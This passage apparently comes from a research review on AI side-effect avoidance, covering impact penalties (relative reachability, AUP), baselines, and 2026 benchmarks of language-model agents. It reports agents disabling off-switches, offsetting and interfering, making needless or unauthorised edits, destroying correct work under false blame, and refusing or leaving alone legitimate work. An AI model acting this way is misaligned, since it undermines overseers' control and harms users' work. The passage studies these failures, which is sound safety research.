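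Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), answered that agents hold optimistic predictions with varying degrees of confidence. An innate, confident prediction of adequate blood sugar persists through a famine and drives the search for food. A hunger striker temporarily holds a social expectation with more confidence than the bodily one. They add that the theory is testable because, once an organism's initial expectations are fixed, everything else about its behaviour has to follow from them.

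Seth, Millidge and colleagues give a second answer in *Curious Inferences* (2020). They argue that an agent that minimises surprise over a long future has a reason to gather information now, because knowing its surroundings will spare it surprises later. This gives the agent a reason to leave an unfamiliar room, but the reason disappears when little is left to learn. Seth and colleagues concede that the approach may not explain the details of why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry.

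In their reply, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone add an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the dark room, so that it meets every bodily expectation. It still seems unlikely that anyone would stay. An agent that optimistically expects friends and hikes will leave, but those expectations count as optimistic only because the agent wants friends and hikes. Pessimistic predictions are also a problem, because someone who predicts that they will drink too much tonight may ask friends to stop them, whereas an agent that acts to fulfil its predictions should drink more. Sun and Firestone also object to the long-run answer, because nobody has said how long the run is and a terminally ill patient may still take an exciting last trip.

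Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, also objects that a system that passes on only its errors may need many rounds of correction to reach the right answer, which would be too slow in an emergency such as a lion approaching.

### Whether the value lies in the expectations

The reply does seem to move the value out of predictability and into the expectations, and a short calculation shows how completely it can do so. Take any reward r(s) over a finite list of states, and define a fixed expectation

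p(s) = e^r(s) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^r(s) over all the states, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Then log p(s) = r(s) − log Z. The two rewards differ by the same constant in every state, so in a task of fixed length, or one that never ends, they rank all policies alike. For the server, a point per healthy minute and 0 otherwise becomes an expectation of health with a probability of 0.73 and of failure with 0.27. The logarithms are −0.31 and −1.31, exactly one point apart.

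An agent that minimises surprise relative to fixed expectations can therefore prefer any states, including noise or constant repairs, because those expectations determine its preferences and predictability adds nothing further. If the agent instead learns its expectations entirely from its own history, predictability does determine what it seeks, but the dark room becomes attractive again.

Defenders of the theory can accept much of this. Van de Cruys and colleagues hold that there is no essential difference between a goal and a prediction, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* credits "prior preferences" with solving the dark-room problem. Defenders say the theory also explains how organisms acquire these expectations and when they act on them rather than revise them. That may be valuable in biology, where evolution has supplied the initial expectations. But the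 designer of an artificial agent has to supply them, and choosing what the agent should expect is then the same task as choosing which states to reward.

Berseth and colleagues started the Tetris agent's model with pictures of a board they wanted, such as a checkerboard pattern, and the agent arranged its blocks to imitate them. A designer could likewise start a server agent's model with records from a week of normal operation. An unplugged server would then be surprising, at least until the agent's own experience outweighed the records, but a planned move to new machines would be surprising too.

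## Penalties for disturbing the environment

SMiRL rewards an agent for keeping its surroundings familiar, whether the agent or something else would have changed them. Other researchers have tried to penalize an agent only for the changes it makes itself.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for crossing a room and loses 1 point for every move. A vase stands on the shortest path, and going around it takes two extra moves. Nothing in the reward refers to the vase, so the robot walks through it and saves 2 points. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the room may also contain a laptop, a cat and a stack of sorted papers, and nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, relate this to the frame problem of early AI research, the difficulty of stating everything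 that an action does not change. They subtract a general penalty for change instead:

reward = r − λ · d(s′, b)

Here r is the task reward, s′ is the new state, b is the baseline the designer compares it with, d measures how far apart the two are, and λ is the weight of the penalty. A flat ban on irreversible acts would be simpler, but it would forbid making an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. With a penalty, a large reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for the eggs, while the 2 points the robot saves do not outweigh the penalty for the vase.

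### Measuring how much has changed

Counting the differences between the current state and a baseline state is a poor measure of disturbance, because pushing a box aside counts as much as wedging it into a corner where nobody can retrieve it. Another simple measure is whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. But a penalty based on this measure reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

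Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which is the average loss of access to all possible states:

d(s′, b) = (1/N) × the sum over all states y of max(R(b; y) − R(s′; y), 0)

N is the number of states. In the simplest version, R(x; y) is 1 if the agent can get from x to y and 0 if it can't. A discounted version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach, so it also penalizes changes that the agent could reverse with some effort.

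Suppose the room has two rows of three squares. The robot starts at the top left, its goal is at the top right, and the vase stands between them. A state is the robot's position together with the vase's condition. There are 6 states with a broken vase but only 5 with an intact one, because the robot cannot enter the vase's square without breaking it. The robot can reach all 11 states at the start but only 6 after breaking the vase, so the penalty is 5/11, or about 0.45. If this penalty is applied once, it outweighs the 2 points saved by the direct route when λ is above 4.4. The detour along the bottom row has no penalty because all 11 states remain reachable.

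The plain average becomes less sensitive as the damage grows. If a robot can break any of a hundred vases on a shelf, each broken vase halves the number of states it can still reach. The first adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25 and the tenth only about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people care about. This could correct the problem, but somebody has to supply the weights.

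Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced access to states with the ability to achieve goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary rewards that the agent never actually receives. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest return the agent could get under that reward after taking action a in state s. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

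penalty(s, a) = the sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The designer divides the penalty by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅) so that the units of the auxiliary rewards do not matter. The designer then subtracts λ times the result from the task reward.

In the room with the vase, suppose γ is 0.9 and there are two auxiliary rewards. The first gives a point for each step on which the vase is intact, and the second gives a point for each step the robot spends on the goal square. If the robot stands still for a step, the highest returns it can still get are 10 and 8.1. If it steps onto the vase, they are 0 and 9, which differ from the returns for standing still by a total of 10.9. This is the penalty, and dividing it by 18.1, the sum of the returns for standing still, scales it to 0.60. If the robot steps down to begin the detour, the returns are 10 and 7.29, so the penalty is 0.81, or 0.04 after scaling.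 Over the whole trip, the scaled penalties add up to about 0.71 for the shortcut and 0.19 for the detour.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises gains in ability as well as losses, so the robot is penalised for getting closer to its goal as well as for breaking the vase. Turner and colleagues chose this with shutdown in mind. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, disabling the off-switch greatly increases what it can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also hinder the agent from bringing about desirable changes.

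AUP does not require the designer to include the right goals in the auxiliary set. Turner and colleagues drew these goals at random in their experiments, and five were enough. They argue that the ability to achieve one goal usually goes along with the ability to achieve others, since, for example, broken equipment hinders almost any goal in a factory.

### Baselines on a conveyor belt

To compare baselines, Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in a small grid with a conveyor belt. In one version, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it when it arrives. The agent has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. If the baseline is the starting state, the eaten sushi counts as damage even though the agent didn't cause it. Agents with this baseline learned to take the dish off the belt before the person could eat it.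 This is interference, because the agent prevents a change that someone else would rightly bring about.

A baseline of inaction from the start avoids this problem. It is the state that would exist now if the agent had never done anything, and in that state the person has eaten the sushi too. But in another version the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation on every remaining step. Agents with this baseline often took the vase off, collected their 50 points and then put it back to be broken, which researchers call offsetting. (The version of relative reachability without discounting or a charge for gains escaped this, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so costs nothing.)

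Turner and colleagues introduced a third baseline, inaction from the last step, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized only once for saving the vase, when it saves it, and gains nothing by putting it back. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent is not penalized. The usual remedy is to compare two simulated futures, one after the action and one after doing nothing, with the agent idle from then on in both.

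Even that remedy can fail. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to go to a shop. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The simulation penalizes the agent for the vase as soon as it opens the door, because an idle agent would not close it. Once outside, the agent has already received the penalty, so the penalty gives it no reason to close the door. It would have a reason if the baseline were inaction from the start.

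Krakovna and colleagues recommend using an agent that does nothing as the baseline, combined with a reward for being able to carry out possible future tasks. A task counts only to the extent that the idle agent could also complete it. If the agent could finish a task in 3 steps and the idle agent would need 5, the reward is γ⁵ rather than γ³, where γ is the discount factor. An agent therefore earns nothing by saving sushi that a person would otherwise have eaten, because tasks that involve the sushi would have been impossible anyway. Under their formal test, an agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed, some policy earns more than the baseline policy. They prove that their method creates no such incentive in any environment without chance events.

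But using inaction from the start as the baseline again gives the agent a reason to offset, or undo, its own effects. This is desirable when the agent closes the door, but not when it puts the vase back on the belt. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain that opening the door is a means to the task, whereas keeping the vase intact is its purpose. A designer could prevent unwanted offsetting by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase stays safe, but the agent would then have a reason to resist being switched off. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal model of the environment to protect effects that follow from achieving the goal while letting the agent undo the rest. They leave open how to do this for tasks without a clear end.

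Doing nothing may not be safe in tasks that require constant control. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) note in *SafeLife 1.0* that an agent driving a car might conclude that the least disruptive course is to take its hands off the wheel. Krakovna and colleagues had pointed out a related problem: on a winding road, a driver who went idle at any point would crash, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

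None of the three baselines suits an agent that looks after a server. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to obstruct the owner's move to new machines. If it is inaction from the start, then after a few months the penalty compares the server with one that crashed long ago, so every healthy minute counts as a deviation. If it is inaction from the last step, the agent is penalized for each repair but not for letting the server fail. An impact penalty therefore can't replace a state reward for keeping the server healthy, but it can supplement one by discouraging needless changes, at least those that are hard to undo.

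### Tests in small grids

Turner and colleagues compared several designs in five grids. The agent had to do its task without pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt (a test for offsetting), or stopping a pallet on its way to a person (a test for interference).

| Design | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Offsetting | Interference |
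|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, inaction from the last step | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, inaction from the start | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, charge for losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, learned without a model of the grid | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
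| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

Relative reachability did badly here mainly because this version used inaction from the start as its baseline and penalized only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and also penalized gains. In the 2018 tests of Krakovna and colleagues, both measures handled the sushi, the vase and a box that could get stuck in a corner when the baseline was inaction from the last step. The choice of baseline thus mattered more than the choice between the two measures.

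Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with a starting-state baseline left the off-switch alone, but Turner and colleagues found that the equivalent AUP agent disabled it. The weight of the penalty may explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues tuned it separately for each test, whereas Turner and colleagues kept it at 0.67 for this comparison and reported that their agent would leave the switch alone only with a weight above 1.

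The only design that passed every test had a perfect model of its grid and planned nine steps ahead. The version that learned without such a model failed the off-switch test because it compared outcomes only one step ahead, when the effect of disabling the switch was still small.

### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to test agents in a more complicated world. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies at every step depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent walks through the grid and creates or removes living cells. Its progress reward is 3 points for each new cell in a marked area and 1 point for each unwanted red cell it removes, and it loses the same amounts if it undoes this work.

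Green patterns that don't affect the reward lie around and between the agent's targets. Many are fragile, and a careless agent can set off changes that spread far beyond the cells it touched. Wainwright and Eckersley measure side effects by comparing the green cells with those on a board that developed without the agent. Some boards develop randomly, so they average across 1,000 later states of each board in the comparison. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) notes that in levels that change by themselves, the agent also has to learn which changes it caused. Agents that Wainwright and Eckersley trained on the task reward alone did their tasks well but tended to cause large side effects.

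In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. They let an agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress each view of the board into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. This number had no known connection to green cells or the task.

How much AUP reduced side effects varied with the task. In levels that kept producing new cells at random, the AUP agent caused 39% of the side effects of an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty, and earned 111% of its reward. In an easy level where the agent had to build patterns among still ones, it caused about 28% of the side effects. In a more crowded version it caused 63% and earned less reward, and in a task of removing red cells it caused about three quarters. A simpler penalty on every cell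 that differed from its starting state reduced side effects more than AUP did in the removal task and the crowded level, but it usually left the agent with no reward in the levels that kept producing new cells.

These agents were tested on the same eight levels they had trained on. In another experiment with more levels, side effects tended to increase, although AUP still caused fewer than training without a penalty. Turner and colleagues suggest that AUP sometimes raised the task reward because the penalty acted as a kind of shaping that sped up learning. An agent that already had the best policy for the task could not benefit from this.

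### How heavy the penalty should be

When Turner and colleagues increased the penalty weight in SafeLife, the agent became more cautious and eventually stopped moving. The same happened in the small grids, where reaching the goal earned 1 point but ended the episode, so the agent could no longer achieve any auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore exactly λ. When λ was above 1, it exceeded the reward, and the agent never finished.

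In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) prove that a large enough penalty weight λ makes the agent choose the safe default action every time, if there are finitely many states and actions and every alternative to the default carries some penalty. The threshold is the largest ratio of gain to penalty among the alternatives. For example, if the best repair is worth 4 points more than doing nothing and carries a penalty of 0.5, the agent stops making it once λ reaches 8.

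A useful weight must lie between this limit and the point where the agent starts to cause harm. In the room with the vase, the detour earns 6 points and the shortcut 8. With the AUP penalties of 0.19 and 0.71 and no discounting, the robot breaks the vase if λ is below about 3.9, takes the detour if λ is between about 3.9 and 31, and stands still if λ is higher. A designer can find that range by starting with a high weight and lowering it step by step, as Turner and colleagues suggest for small grids. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range may be so narrow elsewhere that a single step turns an idle agent into a harmful one.

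The range of workable weights narrows when the task requires a large change. Moving a server to new machines alters nearly everything about it, so the weight has to be low enough to permit the move, but a weight that low may also let the agent delete an old backup along the way. Chaotic surroundings create a similar problem. Almost any movement changes the weather eventually, and the better an agent could predict such effects, the larger the penalty it would incur for walking across a room. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein (2017) proposed describing the world in coarser terms and comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of individual histories. An agent's steps may change which day a storm arrives without changing how likely storms are. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working penalty that compared probabilities in this way.

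*best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* adds that competition and social pressure encourage people to cut corners on safety measures. The SafeLife results suggest that a penalty does not always lower performance, though it did in the more crowded level.

### Welcome and unwelcome change

Sometimes no weight on the penalty produces the desired behavior. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a little toxic waste, and another produces a larger mass of harmless oxygen. If both yield the same amount of product, the agent prefers the toxic reaction at every positive weight, until the weight is so high that it shuts the plant down. The penalty would also discourage the agent from using a free way of capturing carbon dioxide if it found one.

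One reply is that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so most large changes make things worse. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) extended this idea by inferring people's wishes from the state in which an agent finds a room. If a vase on the floor is intact, people must have been walking around it. This method helps with vases but not with the chemical plant, where the agent has to choose between two kinds of change.

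Another reply is to choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people want. Turner and colleagues suggest first training an agent to handle vases, clean and make widgets, then using what it has learned as the auxiliary goals for a more ambitious task. The penalty would then apply to anything that affected those activities. This is much less work than listing every possible accident, but the designer has to know which activities matter. Lindner and colleagues propose that the agent ask a person when the penalty is large. The person could then approve the oxygen and reject the toxic waste.

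*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives human approval an even larger role. Its agent has five separate rewards, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. The impact term adapts AUP to an agent that is uncertain about the state of the world, and it penalizes changes in the auxiliary rewards the agent expects. The weights are so far apart that no gain on the task can justify more than a minimal impact. An agent acting alone under this ranking would probably do nothing, but in Nayebi's one-step model the best policy is always to propose an action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the agent off. The model also assumes that the world does not change when the agent does nothing, so on a conveyor belt it would seem to count the eaten sushi as a deviation, as a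 starting-state baseline does. The paper presents proofs and does not measure how trained agents behave.

Overman and Bayati adapted AUP to language model agents, for which nobody can compute the best return under each auxiliary reward. They replaced those returns with scores from other models. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a safe default action. The weight changes after every step:

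new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

where the loss measures the harm observed on that step, α is the rate of harm that the owner will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. They prove that the average loss ends up at or below α, however events unfold, provided that the default action is harmless.

One test of such a penalty used text adventure games in which a player can lie, steal or hurt people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them on values such as honesty and fairness. In one game, the player's rate of avoidable violations was 21.5% without a penalty. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the game reward stayed about the same. With a target of 5%, the rate fell to 6.2%, but the reward dropped from 54 to 39.5, not far above the 35 earned by always taking the safest action. These averages come from only ten runs of 100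 steps.

This method avoids having to guess the right weight, but it relies on a separate judgement of what counts as harm. In the games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made that judgement using ethical categories written by people. The agent also becomes less cautious whenever nothing goes wrong. With α and η both at 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and each harmless step lowers it by 0.01. On a server that has long been healthy, λ would keep falling until the agent did some damage. The basic formula even allows λ to become negative, which would reward the agent for departing from the safe action. A floor at zero, which Overman and Bayati use in another experiment, prevents that but leaves the agent with no penalty at all after a long period without harm. They acknowledge that the method controls the long-run rate of harm and is less suited to rare catastrophes, which are the main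 thing a caretaker has to prevent on most servers.

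## Whether language model agents leave alone what needs no change

Overman and Bayati restrained a language model with an external penalty on its actions while it played. Most deployed agents have no such penalty, so whether they leave a working program or a healthy server alone depends on their training and instructions. In 2026 several research groups tested this with tasks in which the agent should change nothing, or only what the user had asked for.

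### What the usual rewards leave out

Developers commonly train coding agents with an outcome reward. The agent gets a bug report and a copy of the program, works for as many steps as it needs, and earns 1 point if the program then passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise. In 2024 Amrith Setlur and colleagues proposed rewarding each step of a model's reasoning instead. The reward for a step equals the change in the chance of reaching the right answer. They estimated that chance from how often another model succeeds when it continues from that point. A step that raises the chance from 0.4 to 0.7 earns 0.3. This is a progress reward in which the chance of failure replaces the distance D.

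Now suppose the bug report is out of date and the program already works correctly. The outcome reward is 1 whether the agent changes nothing or rewrites half the program without failing a test. The step reward is 0 in both cases, because the chance of success stays at 1 throughout. Both rewards penalise damage that the tests detect, but neither favours leaving the program alone over changing it needlessly.

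Many training algorithms for language models compare several attempts at the same task and make attempts like those that score above the average more likely. If an agent makes eight attempts at the outdated report, edits the program in five of them and breaks nothing, all eight attempts score 1. None is above the average, so the agent learns nothing from the task. If a needless edit scored 0, the average would be 0.375. The three attempts without an edit would be 0.625 above it, and training would make the agent more likely to leave the program alone.

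Adding outdated reports to the training tasks is therefore not enough if the reward stays the same. For example, an agent that can't tell outdated reports from real ones has to treat them alike. If its edits fix 70% of real bugs and break 2% of sound programs, a reward for passing tests favors editing over abstaining unless more than 97% of the reports are outdated. If needless edits get no reward, abstaining is better once 41% are outdated. An agent that learned to tell the two kinds of report apart would get a higher reward in both cases, but the increase would be much larger in the second.

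Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that benchmarks and product statistics both encourage agents to act rather than stop. A benchmark that counts finished tasks gives full credit to an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number, and may give none to an agent that stops to ask. They cite Kapoor and colleagues' observation that graders for web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

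Some benchmarks reward inaction, though. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also report that an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, which was higher than GPT-4o's score. A grader that only compares the final state with the expected one will reward inaction wherever the expected state matches the starting state.

### Bugs that somebody has already fixed

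Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*. They picked 200 reports at random from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, each with the repair that the project accepted and tests to check it. They applied each repair in advance, then gave the agent the report as if the bug were still there. The agent could add tests, comments and documentation, but any change to the working code counted as a failure. Such situations are not rare, since an earlier study they cite found that duplicates can make up as much as 49% of bug reports.

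They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B. The agents made needless changes in 35 to 65% of cases, although they could run the program and read its history, in which the latest entry was the repair. (All four developers have since released newer models.)

The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models. They also tested some of these instructions on 150 half-fixed programs, each containing a failed repair by GPT-5 nano, a weaker model. These programs still needed changes, so leaving them alone was wrong. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent left the code alone.

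| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6, fixed code | GPT-5.4 mini, fixed code | Sonnet 4.6, half-fixed code | GPT-5.4 mini, half-fixed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0 | 60.5 | 70.7 | 77.3 |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5 | 36.5 | – | – |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5 | 47.5 | – | – |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or report that it is absent and change nothing | 80.5 | 88.5 | 81.3 | 93.6 |

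Instructing the models to reproduce the bug made no difference to Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini more likely to edit, even though a bug that is gone cannot be reproduced. Both models improved only when told that changing nothing was acceptable. None of the instructions clearly affected how many real bugs the models fixed.

Records of Sonnet 4.6's actions help explain this. Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify what the agent did in each run. When told to reproduce and fix the bug, the agent acknowledged in 79.5% of runs that it was already fixed, but left the code alone in only 65.5%. When given the option to change nothing, it acknowledged the fix in 81.0% of runs and left the code alone in 80.5%. The agent recognised the fix about as often in both cases, but in the second it knew that it could succeed without an edit. Højmark and colleagues had similarly found that o3's behaviour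 depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

Among the runs in which Sonnet 4.6 had only the bug report and edited needlessly, 87.1% changed something other than the reported bug, and 47.1% included a change that did not affect what the program did. An agent that believed it had to submit a change would behave like this. GPT-5.4 classified the changes, and people who checked 50 runs agreed with about 80% of its labels. It identified changes without effect more often than they did.

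More reasoning did not help much, as GPT-5.4 mini abstained in 61.5% of cases at its lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at its highest, a difference well within the margin of error. Better evidence helped somewhat. When the project already contained a test for the repaired bug, abstention rose to 72.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and 70.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. When the agents had no history and had to set up the program themselves, abstention fell to 50.0% and 52.5%, respectively.

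The instruction that worked best on fixed code also made both models more likely to leave half-fixed code alone. The rate of successful repairs fell from 8.7% to 6.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 5.3% to 2.9% for GPT-5.4 mini, but these drops were again within the margin of error. Most of the edits that the instruction prevented would have failed anyway.

The results on half-fixed programs also make it doubtful that "action bias" is the whole explanation. Given only the bug report, GPT-5.4 mini edited 39.5% of the sound programs and 22.7% of the half-fixed ones. Sonnet 4.6 edited 35.0% and 29.3%, respectively. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different bugs. Still, a bias toward acting would not by itself lead agents to edit sound code more often than faulty code. The models also seem to be poor at telling the two apart. Both kinds of program already contain a change aimed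 at the reported bug, and the agents may often take this as proof that the bug is gone.

These figures measure how often agents make unneeded changes, not how much harm those changes do. An extra safety check that never runs counts as a failure, just as a change that breaks the program does.

### Requests that call for a pause

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents hold back for reasons other than an outdated report. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated working environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair but not the other, which differs in a single detail that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing parameter, contradictory evidence or a tool that fails. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0, and one that chooses at random scores at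 most 25%.

The researchers tested 17 models: GPT-4o and five versions of GPT-5 up to 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro, and six open-weight models from MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, handling 59.5% of the pairs correctly, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and abstained correctly on 59.1% of the others. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Gemini 3 Flash was at the other extreme, with 91.7% for acting and 43.6% for abstaining.

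Agents were no more careful when a task would change something. They refused 63.0% of the tasks that involved changes and 62.0% of those that only asked for information. Seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In scenarios where the warning sign appeared only during the work, the agent had already received it in 74% of the failures and went ahead anyway.

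In 17.8% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent took no critical action but did not say that it was declining. Liu and colleagues counted these runs as failures, although such an agent would leave a server intact. The 59.1% is therefore too pessimistic as a measure of whether agents leave things alone.

An agent can also do what the user asked and then make changes the user didn't ask for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised, and a program checks every change the agent makes against that list. Formal impact penalties are meant to work without such a list, which somebody has to write for each task.

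Across 11 models and 2,211 runs, agents made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of runs. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included such a change, and a test that checked only the goal would have passed them. The rate was highest, at 38.8%, when the request was ambiguous, for instance when a user asked the agent to forward an email and two emails fitted the description. The agents had been explicitly told to ask in such cases. In the remaining tasks the rate was 8.4%, or 4.1% among runs that achieved the goal, so more than half of the violations in these tasks occurred in runs that also missed the goal, as when an agent answered the wrong email.

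The tasks that come closest to testing for needless disturbance are those that tempt the agent to do more than the user asked. For example, a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket. Agents made unauthorised changes in 11.0% of runs on tasks like this.

Agents do not seem to need unauthorised changes to achieve their goals. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 achieved the goal about equally often, in 88.1% and 87.6% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of unauthorised changes, 5.5%, and Qwen 3.5 Plus the highest, 25.9%. The other models tested were GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The check covers only whether changes were permitted, so some of the unauthorised ones may have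 been welcome.

### Finished work under a false accusation

*YOU'RE RIGHT, LET ME FIX IT* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents CAVE-Bench, a set of 365 tasks in which an agent completes or takes over correct work, then encounters a false claim, in a message or a file, that the work caused a later problem. The agent can find evidence that supports the work, but the fact that would settle the dispute is in a system it cannot reach. It should therefore keep the work and ask for the missing evidence.

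In one task, an infrastructure lead blames an approved certificate setting for an error on a website. No replacement certificate exists, so removing the setting would take the site's secure connection offline. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this but still removed the setting. Given the same evidence, three other models kept it and asked the certificate provider to check.

The researchers tested 14 models in the Claude Code harness and replayed later events, such as visitors connecting to the site, to see what had stopped working. The share of runs in which a model damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.06% (MiniMax-M2.7). It was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5, 23.4% for Kimi K3, 27.3% for Grok 4.5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other models tested were GLM-5.2, Hy3, MiniMax-M3, Kimi K2.7 Code and four Qwen models between versions 3.5 and 3.8. This is the most recent group of models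 in any of the four benchmarks, though newer models have appeared since.

Weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then did the damage. Stronger models did less damage overall, but when they did any, they had more often cited the evidence in favour of the work first, as Opus 5 had in 59% of its damaging runs. Agents that had completed and verified the work themselves used the evidence to resist the accusation about 7 percentage points less often than agents that had inherited it.

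When falsely accused, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 together damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs across four harnesses. A written rule that the agent must present new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work cut this to 13.2%. Blocking irreversible commands whenever the agent seemed to be giving in cut it to 10.8%. Because all the accusations were false, an agent that never touched finished work would have had a perfect score. The figures do not measure how many justified corrections the same measures would prevent.

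In CAVE-Bench, a person in authority says that the work is broken, which gives the agent a reason to act, even if a bad one. Some of the damage may therefore come from deference rather than a bias towards action, and the same agents might leave the work alone if nobody complained.

### Agents that hold back too much

The half-fixed programs give the clearest evidence of the opposite failure, which is not changing what needs to be changed. Both models left more than 70% of these programs alone, even with no mention of abstaining. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite further evidence from chat, where two benchmarks, OR-Bench and XSTest, show that models trained for safety also refuse harmless requests, for instance because they resemble harmful ones.

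They also tested their own remedy, a check that stops an agent before it uses a tool if it lacks some information, confirmation or authority. In 144 scenarios with seven families of models, the check blocked 87.5 to 91% of hazardous actions. Usability on authorized tasks was 75 to 92%, so the check also got in the way of a good deal of legitimate work. They report that the models themselves erred in opposite directions, depending on the family.

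Excessive caution is harder to measure in the paired tasks of Liu and colleagues. The models failed about a fifth of the tasks they should have carried out, but a model can fail such a task because it is too cautious or because it lacks skill with the tools. Failures were more common when the task required changes, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of using several tools in sequence.

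All of these benchmarks are limited as tests of caretaking, because in each one somebody asks the agent to do something or complains about its work. None leaves an agent in charge of a healthy system for a week without a request. The closest test is *BioBlue*, in which small models sometimes kept adding to a variable that was already too high. An agent that makes a needless edit in response to an outdated bug report might do nothing when nobody has asked for anything, or it might go looking for bugs.

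### Rewarding small edits and no edits

Several groups have tried directly to train models to change only what they need to. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, studied models that repair a real fault but rewrite much more than necessary. They introduced one or two small faults into each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair. In one case, changing one line was enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted 5 lines and inserted 60, and its version passed the same tests.

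They measured the excess e, which is the share of the program that the model changed beyond what the smallest repair required. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of working repairs by 2.3 percentage points. They then trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, with this reward:

reward = 0.1 − e if the repair passes the tests, and −0.2 if it fails

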